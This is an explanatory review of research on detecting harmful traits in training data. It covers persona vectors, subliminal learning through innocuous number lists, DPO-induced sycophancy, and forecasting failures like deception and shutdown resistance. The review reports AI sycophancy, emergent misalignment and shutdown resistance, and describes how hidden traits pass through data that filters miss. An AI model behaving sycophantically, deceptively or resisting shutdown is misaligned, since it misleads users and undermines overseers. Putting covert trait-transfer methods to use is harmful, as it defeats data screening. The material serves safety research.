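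### Looking for a trait in the training data

Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a method for this in 2025. It uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one:

1. Write a description of the trait, and turn it into instructions that bring the trait out and opposite instructions that suppress it.
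2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well it follows the intended persona, and discard the answers that fail.
4. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for each kind of instruction.
5. Subtract one average from the other.

The result is

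v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Researchers can strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model generates text, or weaken it by subtracting one, a method called steering.

To check a dataset before training, the team compares each training response with the response that the model would have written itself. For a prompt x, a training response y and the model's own response y′, the projection difference is

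v · [activation on (x, y) − activation on (x, y′)]

Suppose the responses in dataset A have an average projection of 3.0 on the sycophancy vector, and the model's own answers to the same prompts average 1.0. For dataset B, the figures are 3.5 and 3.3. B's responses are more sycophantic, but the model already answers B's prompts in much the same way. The projection difference is 2.0 for A and 0.2 for B, so training on A should make the model more sycophantic than training on B.

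*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the Anthropic team's vectors predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced. Researchers have since studied where such predictions fail.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) derived the projection difference from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. To simplify the derivation, they ignored the curvature of the loss and assumed that a change in the model's parameters affects training prompts and test prompts alike. The resulting method is about eight times as fast as influence functions, scoring 1,000 examples in 142 seconds instead of 1,161.

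They tested it on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were flawed. Depending on the dataset, the flawed examples contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They then removed the examples that scored highest for evil or sycophancy, trained again on the rest and measured the trait.

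For the evil trait, the projection difference worked better than influence functions when the training data was close to the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice, but it was less reliable on the mathematics data. The derivation suggests this is because the same change in parameters is unlikely to affect answers to mathematics problems and to questions about revenge in the same way.

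The insecure code also shows that testing only the finished model can give a team little reason to suspect a problem in the training data. Qwen's evil score was only about 1 out of 100 after training on the whole dataset, but about ten times as high after training on just the highest-scoring examples.

Kowal and colleagues also trained on real conversations, and skill and harm rose together. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on the English part of the OpenAssistant dataset raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. A team that checked only the benchmark would have missed the rise in the evil score. Training on the 5% of examples with the lowest projections on the evil vector gave the same benchmark score, 67, with an evil score of 0.8. This version of the method skips the model's own responses, which makes it even faster. The 5% result was the best among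 several methods and dataset sizes, so a repeat might be less impressive.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and found that those from the first 0.22% of pretraining could still steer the finished model. A team could therefore extract its vectors once, before alignment training, although the early vectors pointed in a noticeably different direction from the later ones.

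Using the vectors to prevent a trait has been less successful. In preventative steering, a team adds the vector during fine-tuning so that the model learns less of the trait from the data. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on data full of a trait raised its frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%, and that preventative steering only partly suppressed this increase. The vectors also seemed to overlap with the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. In most cases the overlap made the models safer, but sycophancy in a Llama model was an exception. Each result comes from a single run, but a team that corrects one trait this way should still test the others again.

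### Traits that the data doesn't show

Every method of inspecting data assumes that the data contains some sign of the trait. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where the data apparently contains none, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction, and afterwards it is more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

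Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on when teacher and student shared a base model. A short calculation shows why that matters. Let θ be the shared starting parameters and Δ the small change that gives the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The agreement between that step and the teacher's change is

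Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, even numbers, therefore tends to pull the student's parameters towards the teacher's. If the student started from different parameters, the same Δ would have no particular meaning for it. The calculation doesn't say how strong the pull is, and it may be too weak to notice.

This seriously limits data inspection, because the trait lies in small differences between the numbers this teacher chose and those the same model would have chosen without the instruction. The lists look ordinary, so reading them, filtering them by keyword or scoring their quality would not reveal these differences. The same lists could also be harmless for one model and pass on a trait to another.

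Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such effects without training. They built datasets that carried hidden preferences and had people and language models screen out anything related to them. A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge found no trace of the preferences in what remained. The researchers' own method was to average the model's activations over the dataset, add a multiple of that average to the untrained model's activations, and ask the model for its favourite animal, leader or place. The table shows the percentage of answers in which Qwen3 14B named the target.

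| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. For Reagan, the method predicted only a small fraction of the actual rise, and for New York it predicted a rise when the figure fell steeply. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8, so most of the fall came from fine-tuning itself. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which a team can't do before it knows the outcome.

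They also applied the method to four other datasets, two of ordinary instructions and two of code, and predicted how often the trained model would give unsafe answers. The rank correlation between predicted and actual rates, calculated from the published figures, is −0.60. Four datasets are too few for a firm conclusion, but a team using these predictions to choose among them would have done worse than by choosing at random.

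Other work suggests that subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5 7B using LoRA, but the effect depended on the LoRA rank, which limits how complex a change the added parameters can make. When the teacher loved wolves, the student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and nearly disappeared (12.9%) when the rank-32 student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) and tested without one. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

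This fragility means proxies can mislead a team in two more ways: a LoRA run may give the model a trait that the full run would not, and a test without the usual system prompt may miss a trait that users will encounter. Cloud and colleagues saw the most consistent effects in OpenAI models, which they trained through a service whose methods aren't public, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA explains those results too.

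Detection is easier with access to the teacher. Nief and colleagues describe a study by Schrodi and colleagues in which the trait passed to the student through the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. Masking those tokens during training removed the effect. But a team that downloads a dataset may not have the teacher that generated it.

### Sycophancy from ordinary preference data

The number lists are an artificial case. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in the real training data of Olmo 3 7B. In that case, the teachers and the student came from different model families.

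The test used 1,000 factual questions that every tested model answered correctly. Each answer was then challenged in 11 ways to measure how often the model switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3 7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

In nearly half of Olmo 3's DPO pairs, the preferred response comes from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a weak model, Qwen3 0.6B, following the recipe of Geng and colleagues. Such pairs raise benchmark scores, but the strong model also gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the weak one. Training only on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the preferred and rejected responses were swapped.

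Reading the pairs would have suggested the opposite, that the data discourages sycophancy. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a false premise from the user, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

The explanation that Blank and colleagues give starts from DPO's formula. If one teacher writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

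log(probability under the preferred teacher / probability under the rejected teacher)

A behaviour that is 22.5 times as common in the preferred teacher would then receive a reward of about log 22.5, or 3.1. DPO trains the student to be more like the preferred teacher and less like the other, including in ways that don't appear in the examples.

This suggests testing the teachers instead of reading the data. Across 15 DPO runs with different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the student's rate. Fisher's interval is 0.55 to 0.94, but the real uncertainty is greater because the pairs reused nine teachers. This is still the best result for any proxy in this section. The test requires no training run, only access to the teachers and a suspicion about which trait to check.

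Removing 60,000 pairs chosen as bad examples didn't reduce sycophancy, although the same method had previously eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour by removing 30,000. Training on 75,000 random pairs from the strong and weak teachers was enough to produce the full effect, which fits a signal spread thinly over the whole dataset. Changing the teachers did help. The other large part of Olmo 3's data, which draws on 23 models, produced less than half of the full dataset's increase in sycophancy.

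Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models after each training stage and argue that most sycophancy is present by the end of SFT. The scores below are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
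| | Olmo 3 7B | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoing the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flattering in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised Olmo 3's score on all three tests and lowered Tulu 3's on the first. Blank and colleagues also found a slight fall for Tulu 3, but its sycophancy more than doubled when they rebuilt its preference data with the strong and weak Qwen teachers. The studies mainly disagree about the size of the effect on Olmo 3, which was a rise of 3 points in one and 20 in the other. Their tests differ a good deal. Yang and colleagues used mathematical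 and medical questions with increasingly forceful objections, and the SFT model already gave in about 60% of the time.

The SFT checkpoint ranks the models poorly on sycophancy, even though its scores are, on average, almost equal to the final ones. Eight pairs of models have different final scores on the same test, and the SFT scores put only five of those pairs in the right order. On the opinion test, SmolLM3 was the most sycophantic of the three models after SFT and the least sycophantic at the end. These are different models, not competing recipes for one model, so the results are only a rough guide to how the checkpoint would rank recipes.

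### From weaker models to stronger ones

A team can also fine-tune a small model on the same data and see which traits appear. Small models can show emergent misalignment. Nief and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues that found it across several model families and sizes. But the team also needs to know whether the datasets that harm a weak model will harm a strong one.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, provide the largest test so far. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, though not in every combination, and measured 16 kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and resistance to shutdown. They counted a failure as induced if it became significantly more common, and by more than harmless fine-tuning could explain. Forecasters had to predict the results for the five most capable models.

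The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a case with the failure than to a case without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Language models that read a sample of the data | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Three of those models, also shown results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Statistical model that ignores the data | 0.74 |
| Statistical model with a language model's ratings of the data | 0.80 |

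Adding results from weaker models improved all three forecasts, which scored between 0.57 and 0.64 without them. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model, which is encouraging for a team that can afford only one small run. However, the researchers ranked the models by capability, not size. The weaker group includes a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the stronger group includes a Qwen model with 9 billion.

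Testing a dataset on a small stand-in model can show that it is dangerous in general, but may give the wrong answer about what it will do to the target model. Among the weaker models, the choice of dataset accounted for 33% of the variation in whether a failure appeared, the model for 19% and the kind of failure for 8%. The remaining 40% came from noise and from the way particular models reacted to particular datasets.

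The best forecaster has a similar weakness. A language model rates how strongly the data pushes towards each failure, and a simple formula combines the ratings with how common each failure usually is and how often the target already shows it. The formula depends mostly on the highest single rating, so it is better at detecting that a dataset is harmful than at identifying which failure it will cause. It was right about 70% of the time on a balanced set of cases. If it is equally accurate on good and bad cases, and 22 of every 100 cases are bad, as in the test, it would catch about 15 of the bad ones and raise 24 false alarms.

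Chen and colleagues measured the failures only approximately, using multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to filter a real chat dataset, the filtered data did best on those questions for all four models they trained, though it tied with an ordinary filter on one. In longer conversations with GPT-4.1, the advantage over unfiltered data was too small to distinguish from chance. All the experiments used SFT on about 1,000 examples, so they don't show whether the forecasts would work for DPO or reinforcement learning.

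A low rate of misbehaviour in a small model is weak evidence that a larger one will behave well. Blank and colleagues found that larger models were often more sycophantic, with an extreme gap between Qwen3 0.6B and 32B. Loss of ability after RLHF, by contrast, appeared in small models but not in large ones. Subliminal learning is a further problem that better tests of the small model can't solve. If a copy of the target wrote the training data, a hidden trait may pass to the target because the two share their starting parameters. A small stand-in has different parameters and may not pick up the trait from the same data.
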